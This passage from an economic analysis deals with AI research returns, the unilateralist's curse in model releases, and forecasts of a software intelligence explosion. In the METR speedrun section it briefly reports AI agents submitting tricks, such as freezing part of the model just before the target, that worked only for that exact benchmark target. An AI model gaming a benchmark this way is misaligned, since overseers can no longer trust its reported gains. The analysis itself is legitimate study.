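Developers might release too much even if none of them cared about profit or winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, but each of whom can act alone. If an action is harmful overall, it takes only one member who mistakenly thinks otherwise. When each of n developers has a probability p of making this mistake independently, the chance that at least one releases is

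$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If p is 10%, the chance is 41% for five developers and 88% for 20. Most developers judge correctly in both cases, but the most optimistic one decides the outcome.

The probability p depends on how bad the release is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each member estimates the release's value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each member has about a 16% chance of thinking it positive, and with four members the chance of a release is about half. If the true value is −2, the individual chance falls to 2.3%, and even 20 members have only a 37% chance of a release. The curse is worst for actions that are mildly harmful, or whose harm is hard to estimate.

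They propose three kinds of remedy:

- Members can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts.
- Each member can allow for the curse by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else were less optimistic. If true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1 around zero, a member of a group of two should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only on one above 1.
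- Members can defer to the group by following existing laws, holding a majority vote, or acting only if they think a majority would agree.

A majority vote can make a mistaken release much less likely. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three are wrong is under 1%, compared with a 41% chance that at least one is. But Bostrom and colleagues note that limiting the vote to those able to act excludes people who chose not to develop the ability because they thought it was a bad idea, as well as everyone else the action would affect. A vote among AI companies would have both problems, and the companies would first have to agree to hold one.

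These figures assume that developers make mistakes independently. But AI developers read much of the same research, hire from the same pool and run similar tests, so they will often be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%, however many developers there were. Suppose they all share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance is then about 25% for five developers and 49% for 20. Voting would also be less reliable, with a majority of the five wrong about 5% of the time.

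An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledges that people in real cases probably have overlapping information. It also proves that the chance of a mistaken action approaches 100% as the group grows, unless errors in judging the action's value have a maximum size and the action's harm exceeds it. This is the closest theory comes to proving that someone always goes ahead, and it requires an unlimited number of independent decision-makers. Repeated decisions have a similar effect to extra developers. If five developers each made a new, independent decision every year, the chance of a release within three years would be 79%. In practice, a developer that held back last year probably has much the same reasons to hold back this year.

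Critics also question whether the curse is a problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that society already discourages people from acting alone, and that unilateralists such as Harriet Tubman did much good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might have done net harm in the past. But Tubman's example is weak evidence about AI releases, where a developer often stands to profit and others may bear the harm. Profit makes a harmful release more likely than the curse alone would, and sharing information won't help much if the developer already knows about the harm.

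Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a better reason for doubt, which is that institutions often catch such mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite possible side effects, because later trials exist to detect them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI belongs to all three. The receipt reader probably belongs to none, since customers would soon notice its mistakes and could go back to the old version.

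### Where "always" holds

In theory, a developer will almost always release a finished improvement that costs little more to run, requires no work from customers and carries little risk for the developer. Release is even more likely if a rival is about to offer the same thing. Many routine updates probably fit this description. The same theory predicts that developers and users will skip some gains if serving or switching is expensive, or if a better version is coming soon. It also predicts that a developer will withhold a finished model if it expects to pay for enough of the harm the model would cause.

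Before a model is trained, theory gives no general reason to expect that every small improvement will be deployed. The cost of research can end a project, and it also limits how many developers have to decide whether to release a model. If 20 developers could make a harmful model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one releases it would be 88%. If only two could afford to train it, the chance would be 19%. This protection weakens as better methods make the same model cheaper to train, because more developers can then afford it.

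A developer that wants to hold back therefore has good reason to decide before it trains the model. After training, it has already spent the research money, so even a small gain may make release profitable.

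## Economic statistics: how research costs have risen

A developer deciding whether to start work on an improvement needs to know how much more it will cost than the last one. Economists have decades of data on this from outside AI. Most have found that technology kept improving at a steady rate only because people put more and more research into it, though a recent study of patents disputes the usual explanation for this.

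### Growth per researcher

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which calculates research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. In Romer's model this ratio stays constant.

Companies usually report how much they spend on research, so Bloom and colleagues divide that spending by the average income of college-educated men. If that income is $50,000, a laboratory that spends $50 million counts as 1,000 "effective researchers", even if half the money pays for equipment.

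"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology in the US economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines don't explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold while the growth rate of total factor productivity fell by a little under half. Research productivity, which is that growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell 41-fold. At that pace, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

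Most of the 41-fold fall in measured research productivity reflects rising research effort without faster growth. The method has a weakness, because anything that holds growth down, such as a bad regulation, lowers measured research productivity even if researchers are as inventive as ever.

Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy. People kept inventing new technologies, moving from steam to electricity to semiconductors, but these didn't make up for the diminishing returns in old ones.

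### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Progress is easier to measure in computer chips, because transistors can be counted. The number of transistors on a chip doubled steadily from 1971 to 2014, about every two years, as Moore's law predicts. Over the same period, the industry's research effort rose 18-fold, a figure that is the same in the published version of the paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Counting only research closely related to semiconductors reduces the increase to 8-fold, and a broader count raises it to 26-fold.

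Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year while chip density grew by 35% a year (compounded continuously). Dividing 7 by 35 gives a beta of 0.2, if lambda is 1. With those values, Jones's equation gives a rough estimate of progress without the extra researchers. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, chips would have become about 1,000 times denser by 2014, instead of about 3 million times, and density would by then have been doubling about every eight years.

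Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry kept paying because computing is useful almost everywhere, so demand for better chips grew very quickly. In terms of the four-step argument, the value of each gain kept up with its rising cost for the industry as a whole, though several chipmakers stopped trying to make the densest chips.

Crop yields also grew fairly steadily between 1969 and 2009. For corn and soybeans, research effort rose about 6-fold counting work on pesticides and fertilizers, and more than 20-fold counting only breeding and genetic engineering.

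In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compare the years of life saved with the number of clinical trials or scientific publications on each disease. Years saved per trial fell by 5.7% a year for cancer and 7.2% for heart disease. The cancer result depends heavily on the measure, since years saved per publication fell by only 0.6% a year. In two categories of cancer research, productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it declined.

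To check whether these cases were unusual, Bloom and colleagues also studied companies listed on the US stock market. Among 469 firms they could follow over three decades, sales growth per effective researcher fell about 9-fold. Sales are a crude measure of ideas, because a company can also grow by entering a new market or buying a rival. However, the result was similar when they used market value, employment or sales per worker instead.

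Research productivity has also fallen outside the United States. Clancy's review, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reports that economists found similar declines among firms in Germany and steeper ones in China. Results for Japanese manufacturing were mixed, with research productivity rising in some industries and falling in others.

### What "every field" leaves out

Estimates of beta vary greatly between fields. The last column of this table uses Jones's equation to show how much a technology has to improve before the same researchers' proportional progress slows to half its original rate.

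| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | Beta | Improvement that halves the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 | 32-fold |
| Listed firms' sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 88% |
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 23% |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 10% to 17% |
| Cotton yields | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 32%, or never |

The betas come from the 2017 version of Bloom and colleagues' paper. The ranges for corn and cotton reflect different ways of counting research, and by one of those counts cotton research became more productive.

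Chips have by far the lowest positive beta, even though research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. This is because beta measures the fall per doubling of the technology, and chip density doubled more than 20 times. If research effort were frozen, the growth rate would halve after about 14 years in chips and about 20 years in the economy. But chips would become 32 times denser in those 14 years, while the economy's productivity would rise only 23% in 20 years.

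The premise in *From the New World* that every research field has run into diminishing returns is roughly right as a tendency. Besides cotton, there are exceptions among firms. About 12% of the firms that Bloom and colleagues followed for three decades became more productive at research, as did 22% of those they followed for two.

But the essay's conclusion that runaway progress in AI is almost impossible doesn't follow. With lambda at 1, the return to research (r) is 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy. Both fields have diminishing returns, but only the value for chips is above 1, the threshold for automated research to accelerate. Denser chips didn't replace the engineers who designed them, so chip density did not run away. Knowing that a field has diminishing returns is therefore almost no help in predicting whether automating its research would cause a runaway, because we also need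 to know how large those returns are.

Some of the variation comes from how output is measured. If a chip became twice as useful only when its density rose tenfold, measuring usefulness instead of density would raise the beta for chips from 0.2 to about 0.66 and lower r from 5 to 1.5. The betas for transistors and bushels of corn are therefore not strictly comparable, and neither is a good guess for AI.

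### Is steady progress the right standard?

One objection to these measurements is that they set too high a standard for researchers. An OECD essay gives the example of US corn between 1980 and 2008. Agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from about 100 bushels to 150. Because the annual gain stayed the same as yields rose, growth slowed from 1.5% to 1% a year. Bloom and colleagues would call this declining research productivity, but someone who measures progress in bushels might say that research had not become harder.

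In Jones's equation, this is the case where beta is 1. If research effort was constant, corn had a beta of about 1 in these years, far below the 4.5 to 7.2 in the table. The estimates therefore depend heavily on which research is counted.

Clancy replies that people are used to steady percentage growth and plan around it, so the cost of maintaining it is worth knowing. This seems right for AI too, because forecasts usually assume that efficiency will keep multiplying by some factor each year.

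A second objection is that research has aims that the measurements miss. A pest-resistant crop may save farmers money on pesticides without raising yields much, and chip designers care about energy use as well as density. Clancy accepts this but doubts it can explain such large declines. For research productivity in corn to have stayed constant, the share of research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. In chips, the share aimed at density would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%.

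### Less able researchers

Research could also become less productive because the average talent of researchers falls as the sector grows. The people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so a larger sector has to draw on people with less talent for it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that this explains a substantial part of the decline in research productivity.

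For example, suppose a field has 100 researchers who each produce one idea a year, and then hires 100 more who each produce half an idea. Output per researcher falls from 1 to 0.75, even though ideas are no harder to find. It then stays at 0.75 if the field stays at 200 researchers. Ekerdt and Wu call this part of the decline transitional because it ends when research stops taking a growing share of the workforce. They estimate from earnings data that researchers' average ability has fallen substantially.

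Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting researchers according to what companies spend on them, so a less able researcher on a lower salary counts as less than one. But this works only if pay closely tracks research ability. A mediocre researcher who could have been a well-paid manager may cost a laboratory as much as a brilliant researcher.

If Ekerdt and Wu are right, the historical figures overstate how quickly ideas themselves become harder to find. The figures would also be too pessimistic a guide to automated research, because when a company doubles the number of copies of an AI model it runs, the new copies are as able as the old ones. The copies may still duplicate each other's work.

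### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to use?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, raise a more basic problem with dividing growth by the number of researchers. This ratio combines two stages, producing ideas and turning them into higher output. If growth per researcher falls, the cause could be in either stage or unrelated to research.

To separate the stages, Fort and colleagues linked Census Bureau records on US private-sector firms with employees, covering 1977 to 2021, to those firms' patents, which they used as their measure of ideas. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the mid-2010s.

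Among listed companies, however, patents per dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. Bloom and colleagues' evidence on firms came from this group, which accounts for a shrinking share of American invention. Fort and colleagues could match 63% of patents to listed companies at the start of the period and 55% at the end. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70% to 30%, as firms in software, professional services and other sectors patented more.

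Fort and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of patents to research spending, which is roughly the percentage increase in a firm's patents when its spending rises by 1%. It rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the mid-2010s. A firm that doubled its research spending would have expected about 20% more patents at the start and 39% more at the end. These are correlations, and a promising new product might lead a firm to both spend more and patent more. But this could explain the rise in elasticity only if the effect had grown stronger over time.

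These results weaken the older view less than they seem to. An elasticity of 0.48 still means that a firm gets fewer patents per dollar as it spends more. The elasticity also corresponds more closely to lambda than to beta, because it compares different levels of spending by the same firm in the same period.

An industry can get more patents per dollar while its stock of patents grows by a smaller percentage per dollar. Suppose an industry with 100 patents spends $10 million and gains 10 more, so its stock grows by 10%. Later, with 200 patents, it spends another $10 million and gains 15. It gets 50% more patents per dollar, but its stock grows by only 7.5%. If each patent improves technology by a fixed percentage, research has become more productive, but if each adds a fixed amount, research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense has fallen by a quarter.

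Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their elasticities don't guarantee faster growth in the stock of patents. They add that the growth rate of the total US patent stock did rise over the period, with large ups and downs. But research spending almost tripled, so the growth rate would also have had to almost triple for growth per dollar to hold steady.

Their evidence on the second stage is stronger. In the late 1970s, when a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker typically grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012 to 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. This link should have weakened if firms had been patenting large numbers of trivial inventions.

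Fort and colleagues find that growth failed to speed up because firms' growth from causes other than new patents declined, especially after the early 2000s. Between 2007 and 2012, for instance, the total sales of patenting firms fell by about 6% after inflation. Their new patents alone predicted a rise of 2%, but cuts in employment predicted a fall of 5%, and the remaining factors a fall of 3%. The financial crisis was an obvious cause in those years. For the longer decline, Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit less than they used to from each other's ideas, perhaps because the largest companies have become better at excluding competitors. They haven't tested this explanation.

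### What patents miss

Firms keep many inventions secret, and some ideas can't be patented at all. Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas could be the more important source of growth, and could be getting harder to find. The stable link between patents and growth makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

Because patents also vary greatly in importance, Fort and colleagues repeated their tests with citations from other firms' patents and with "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures increased per research dollar over the whole period, although breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom and then fell back.

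They also tested whether the average firm obtained fewer patents over time for a given research effort. Only two of their 18 tests showed a clear decline, but one of those was the most direct test, which compared ordinary patents with research spending. The evidence on whether patents have become harder to obtain is therefore too mixed to conclude that ideas are not getting harder to find.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk goes further than Fort and colleagues and blames markets. It cites research showing that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones, and that firms behind the leaders in their industries catch up more slowly than before. It also cites the fall in the stock market value of the average patent as a sign that good technology now earns smaller rewards. But investors would also value patents less if the inventions had become less useful.

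In the essay's best example, which is hypothetical, researchers keep breeding higher-yielding seeds, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or think they're too risky. Yields stagnate, and an economist who looks only at yields and research spending concludes that ideas have become harder to find. Step 1 of the four-step argument would still be true, since research keeps producing better seeds, but step 3 would fail because nobody plants them.

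Poor competition or slow adoption could well have reduced growth in sales and in the whole economy, so Bloom and colleagues' beta of 3.4 probably overstates how quickly ideas became harder to find. These problems can't easily explain the chip figures, because manufacturers put the denser designs into production on schedule and still needed 18 times the research effort to keep doing so. Algorithmic efficiency in AI is a technical measure like chip density, so slow adoption by customers would not distort it in the same way. For the same reason, it can't show whether a more efficient model raises anyone's output.

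## Measurements of returns to research in AI

To estimate the return to research (r) in AI, we need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow. Outsiders have to estimate both, because the leading companies publish little about how much computing power they use or how many researchers they have.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency triples when developers can reach the same level of performance with a third of the computing power. Measuring this requires each model's release date, test results and training computing power, though the figure for computing power is often a guess.

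Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, describes two methods of estimating how fast AI models become more efficient. One draws a line through models that reached the same level of performance with less and less computing power. This can give absurd results when there are few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computing power. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would rise 244 million-fold.

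The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with hundreds of language models and found that efficiency in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had roughly tripled each year. However, they assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now says is clearly false.

Later estimates, which try to cover the whole training process, are mostly higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold a year by Parker Whitfill and two co-authors. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at models that set a new low for the computing power used to reach a given level of capability.

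Catching up can be much easier than getting ahead. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the computing power. The usual measurements include only the small model's training, so they show a large gain in efficiency. But distillation can't produce a marginal capability gain in this report's sense, because it needs a better model to learn from.

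Ho also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the measured progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks better training data explains much of the difference in efficiency. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If this spending has grown faster than the rest of their research budgets, estimates that leave it out overstate how productive research is.

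### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. They took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones to see how much more computing power it needed. Most of the improvements had each cut the computing power needed by less than half. Together they made the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

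The advantage of transformers grew with the size of the training run. It was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the computing budgets of 2023:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain.
- A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data accounts for 3.7-fold.
- The other improvements they included account for only 2.6-fold.

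The total is about 3,400-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a small training run but improves it 1,000-fold in a run ten billion times larger. A developer that adopted this method and then stopped doing research would still appear to make algorithmic progress each year, as long as it kept buying chips.

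In the earlier example of a freeze on research effort, efficiency still grew 6.5-fold in five years. If most gains depend on larger training runs, efficiency would grow much less under a freeze that also covered the size of training runs. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the improvements that work equally well at any size add up to only about 9% a year.

Their evidence is thin, though. Their largest model had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), which is tiny by current standards, and Ho points out that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because computing power was growing so fast. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work with a fixed amount of it.

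### Calculating r

In Jones's model, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when both rates are steady. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. They cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold.

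Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on people, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and two thirds on computing power, which grows 3.3-fold. In continuous growth rates, its research effort grows by

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2.5 + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 3.3 \approx 1.10$$

This means that effort triples each year. If efficiency also triples, then

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{1.10} \approx 1.0$$

Cunningham and colleagues also use a value of 1, which is exactly the threshold for acceleration in the simple model. The result depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency we use:

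| Source of estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining only | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and co-authors | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 3.7 |

Even 0.7 may be too high, since it includes gains that came from larger training runs, not just from research. If we counted only the improvements that work at any size, r would be below 0.1. That would understate the returns to research, because researchers had to invent the transformer before anyone could scale it up.

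### Chips, money and power

Research effort has grown quickly partly because chip production has. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant.

The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. This can't continue indefinitely if chip sales grow only 2.5-fold a year. A developer that used 2% of the world's new chips for its largest training run would need 4% the next year, and all of them in less than six years.

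Paying for the chips is also getting harder. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build most of the data centers. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that these companies' capital spending was growing faster than the cash from their operations, and that most of them had turned to outside financing or were considering it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their capital spending would exceed that cash in the third quarter.

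Electricity is another constraint, since AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

If r is 1 and growth in research effort slows from threefold to twofold a year, growth in efficiency will eventually slow to twofold as well. Scarcity would cause this slowdown even if no one chose restraint. However, developers can get more research out of the same chips if AI does more of the work. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

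### Can researchers replace chips?

Extra AI researchers may be of little use if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of computing power. If the elasticity is 2, a laboratory will use about 20% more computing power per researcher. If it is zero, the laboratory will keep the ratio fixed, just as a taxi firm needs one driver per taxi however much drivers are paid.

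*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

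But larger models also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero implies that adding researchers without adding experiments would bring almost no extra progress.

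The data are too weak to settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

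An elasticity of 1 lies between these extremes. If computing power also accounts for two thirds of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers while the chips for experiments stay fixed raises research effort by only 26%. Automated research would then accelerate only if r exceeded 3. Of the estimates in the table, only MIRI's is that high, but it measures how quickly developers catch up.

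### Apple-picking and the NanoGPT speedrun

Agents may also run out of improvements they can find. In Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's 2026 "apple-picking" model, research is like an orchard where agents can reach only the low branches. Suppose an agent picks all 30 low apples in an hour and then gets stuck, while a person with a ladder picks five apples an hour all day. The person catches up after six hours. A second agent would halve the time needed to pick the 30 apples but wouldn't increase the total. A better AI model might reach higher branches, which would bring another burst of gains.

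METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems' abilities, looked for this pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that each 1% improvement had recently taken about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. This cost stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a beta close to zero. The contributors said that good ideas had become scarcer but that their tools and intuition had improved. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range, and its estimates of people's hours are rough.

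The cost had been much lower at the start, about $200 for each 1%, when contributors were mostly adapting known techniques. Research productivity therefore fell sharply once they had used up those techniques.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no gains that METR could confirm by repeating the measurements. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, sped up training by about 1.5% and 1%. Opus 4.8 was competitive with people up to a budget of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300. Beyond those budgets, human work was better value.

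These budgets depend on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed $1,000 instead of $2,500 to make a 1% improvement, the budget for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The agents also used chips inefficiently, and METR did not test people and agents working together. Developers have released stronger models since, so the results show the limits of mid-2026 agents better than those of agents in general.

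The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas acceptable, but these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the gain in speed. The other ideas included tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target, which worked only for that exact target. In this case, research yielded small gains that needed no further work to adopt, but the maintainer would still have rejected some of them.

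A large developer has more reason than the volunteers to care about small improvements. If a training run costs $100 million, a 1% saving is worth $1 million, or 400 times what the volunteers spent to find one. Even if a large developer had to spend 100 times as much, the saving would be worth four times the cost of finding it. But many improvements to small models don't carry over to large ones, and the maintainer said the agents' changes were less useful for other models than people's changes usually are.

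The speedrun may also understate the importance of chips. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", but a training run in the contest takes less than two minutes. Testing an idea for a laboratory's largest models takes far more compute.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies describe much larger effects on their own research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several reports from 2026:

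- Anthropic's staff estimated that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code and AI makes her eight times as fast at it. The same project now takes her 65% of the time it used to, so she finishes it only about 1.5 times as fast. The extra code may also be longer than necessary, or serve experiments that nobody would have bothered with before.

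People are also poor judges of their own productivity. METR urges caution about the fourfold figure, as do Cunningham and colleagues, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But if people exaggerate by about the same amount each time, repeated surveys can still show whether the effect is growing.

Spending is better evidence of what a company believes. OpenAI's researchers use about $600 worth of AI a day, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. OpenAI probably wouldn't allow this if it saw no benefit, although it also has an interest in advertising heavy use of its products. But spending is an input to research and doesn't measure the return. If spending grows 100-fold and algorithmic efficiency improves hardly any faster, the return to research has fallen.

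Epoch AI's *AI software progress* examines public code from contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a year, the share of working days on which they merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8%. This supports the claim that AI helps with large pieces of software, but it doesn't show that the software led to better models.

Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic's figure of a fourfold rise in productivity to check whether AI research could already sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1, progress accelerates by itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of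 Opus 4.8. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold.

This conclusion is uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a fourfold rise in productivity would meet it. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. Shortages of chips for experiments would also make the effect on research smaller than the effect on staff productivity.

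### The missing experiments

Better data would narrow these ranges. Estimates of staff growth usually count everyone at a company, including sales staff. Nobody outside the labs knows how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI agents.

Laboratories also benefit from research done elsewhere. In the NanoGPT speedrun, original improvements took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as those that contributors copied from existing work. A laboratory that uses ideas from universities and rivals will likewise seem more productive than its own spending alone would make it. But if outside research has grown more slowly than the laboratories' own, total research effort has grown more slowly than the estimates assume, and r is higher than estimated.

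Experiments could separate these influences. Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would show whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Because such experiments would be expensive, they also propose using AI agents in place of some human staff, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

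Ho would like to see tests like those by Gundlach and colleagues run on much larger models. Only a few companies could afford to do this at the scale of the leading models, and they would have commercial reasons to keep the results secret.

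## Calibrated models: what the returns imply for takeoff speed

Without such experiments, researchers have used the available estimates to model what would happen if AI took over AI research. Forethought published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in March 2025 and added simulations that August in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Three more models followed in 2026. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) included the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues compared how much AI helps researchers with how much it would have to help them for progress to accelerate by itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli) separated gains that make AI cheaper from gains that let it do new tasks.

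| Model | Main assumptions | Result | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI does all AI research; chips are fixed | r is about 0.5 to 2, so an acceleration is plausible | r |
| Forethought, August 2025 | The same, plus a limit to how good software can get | About a 60% chance of acceleration | r, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limit |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of research elsewhere | Runaway growth within six years | The combined strength of all feedback loops |
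| Cunningham and colleagues | r is 1; chips are fixed | Acceleration needs 15% more research effort per point of capability; the rough figure so far is 9% | How much better models help research |
| Tadepalli | AI takes over research tasks gradually; staff and chips are fixed | 49% of simulations accelerate | How fast AI gets cheaper to run |

Most of these models hold the number of chips fixed to test whether better software alone could sustain an acceleration. Developers will probably keep buying chips, which would make progress faster than the models imply.

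### Where the 60% comes from

Forethought's estimate of r starts from image recognition, where the data are best. Each time the number of researchers in that field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. The August paper then adjusted this figure to fit a future laboratory with AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
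| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't find easy gains in ever larger training runs | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up easy gains before full automation | 1.2 |

Small changes to these steps could bring r down to the threshold of 1. In the first adjustment, Forethought multiplied the estimate by 2, while small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If the other steps stay the same, r is about 1.0 with a factor of 1.7 and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5.

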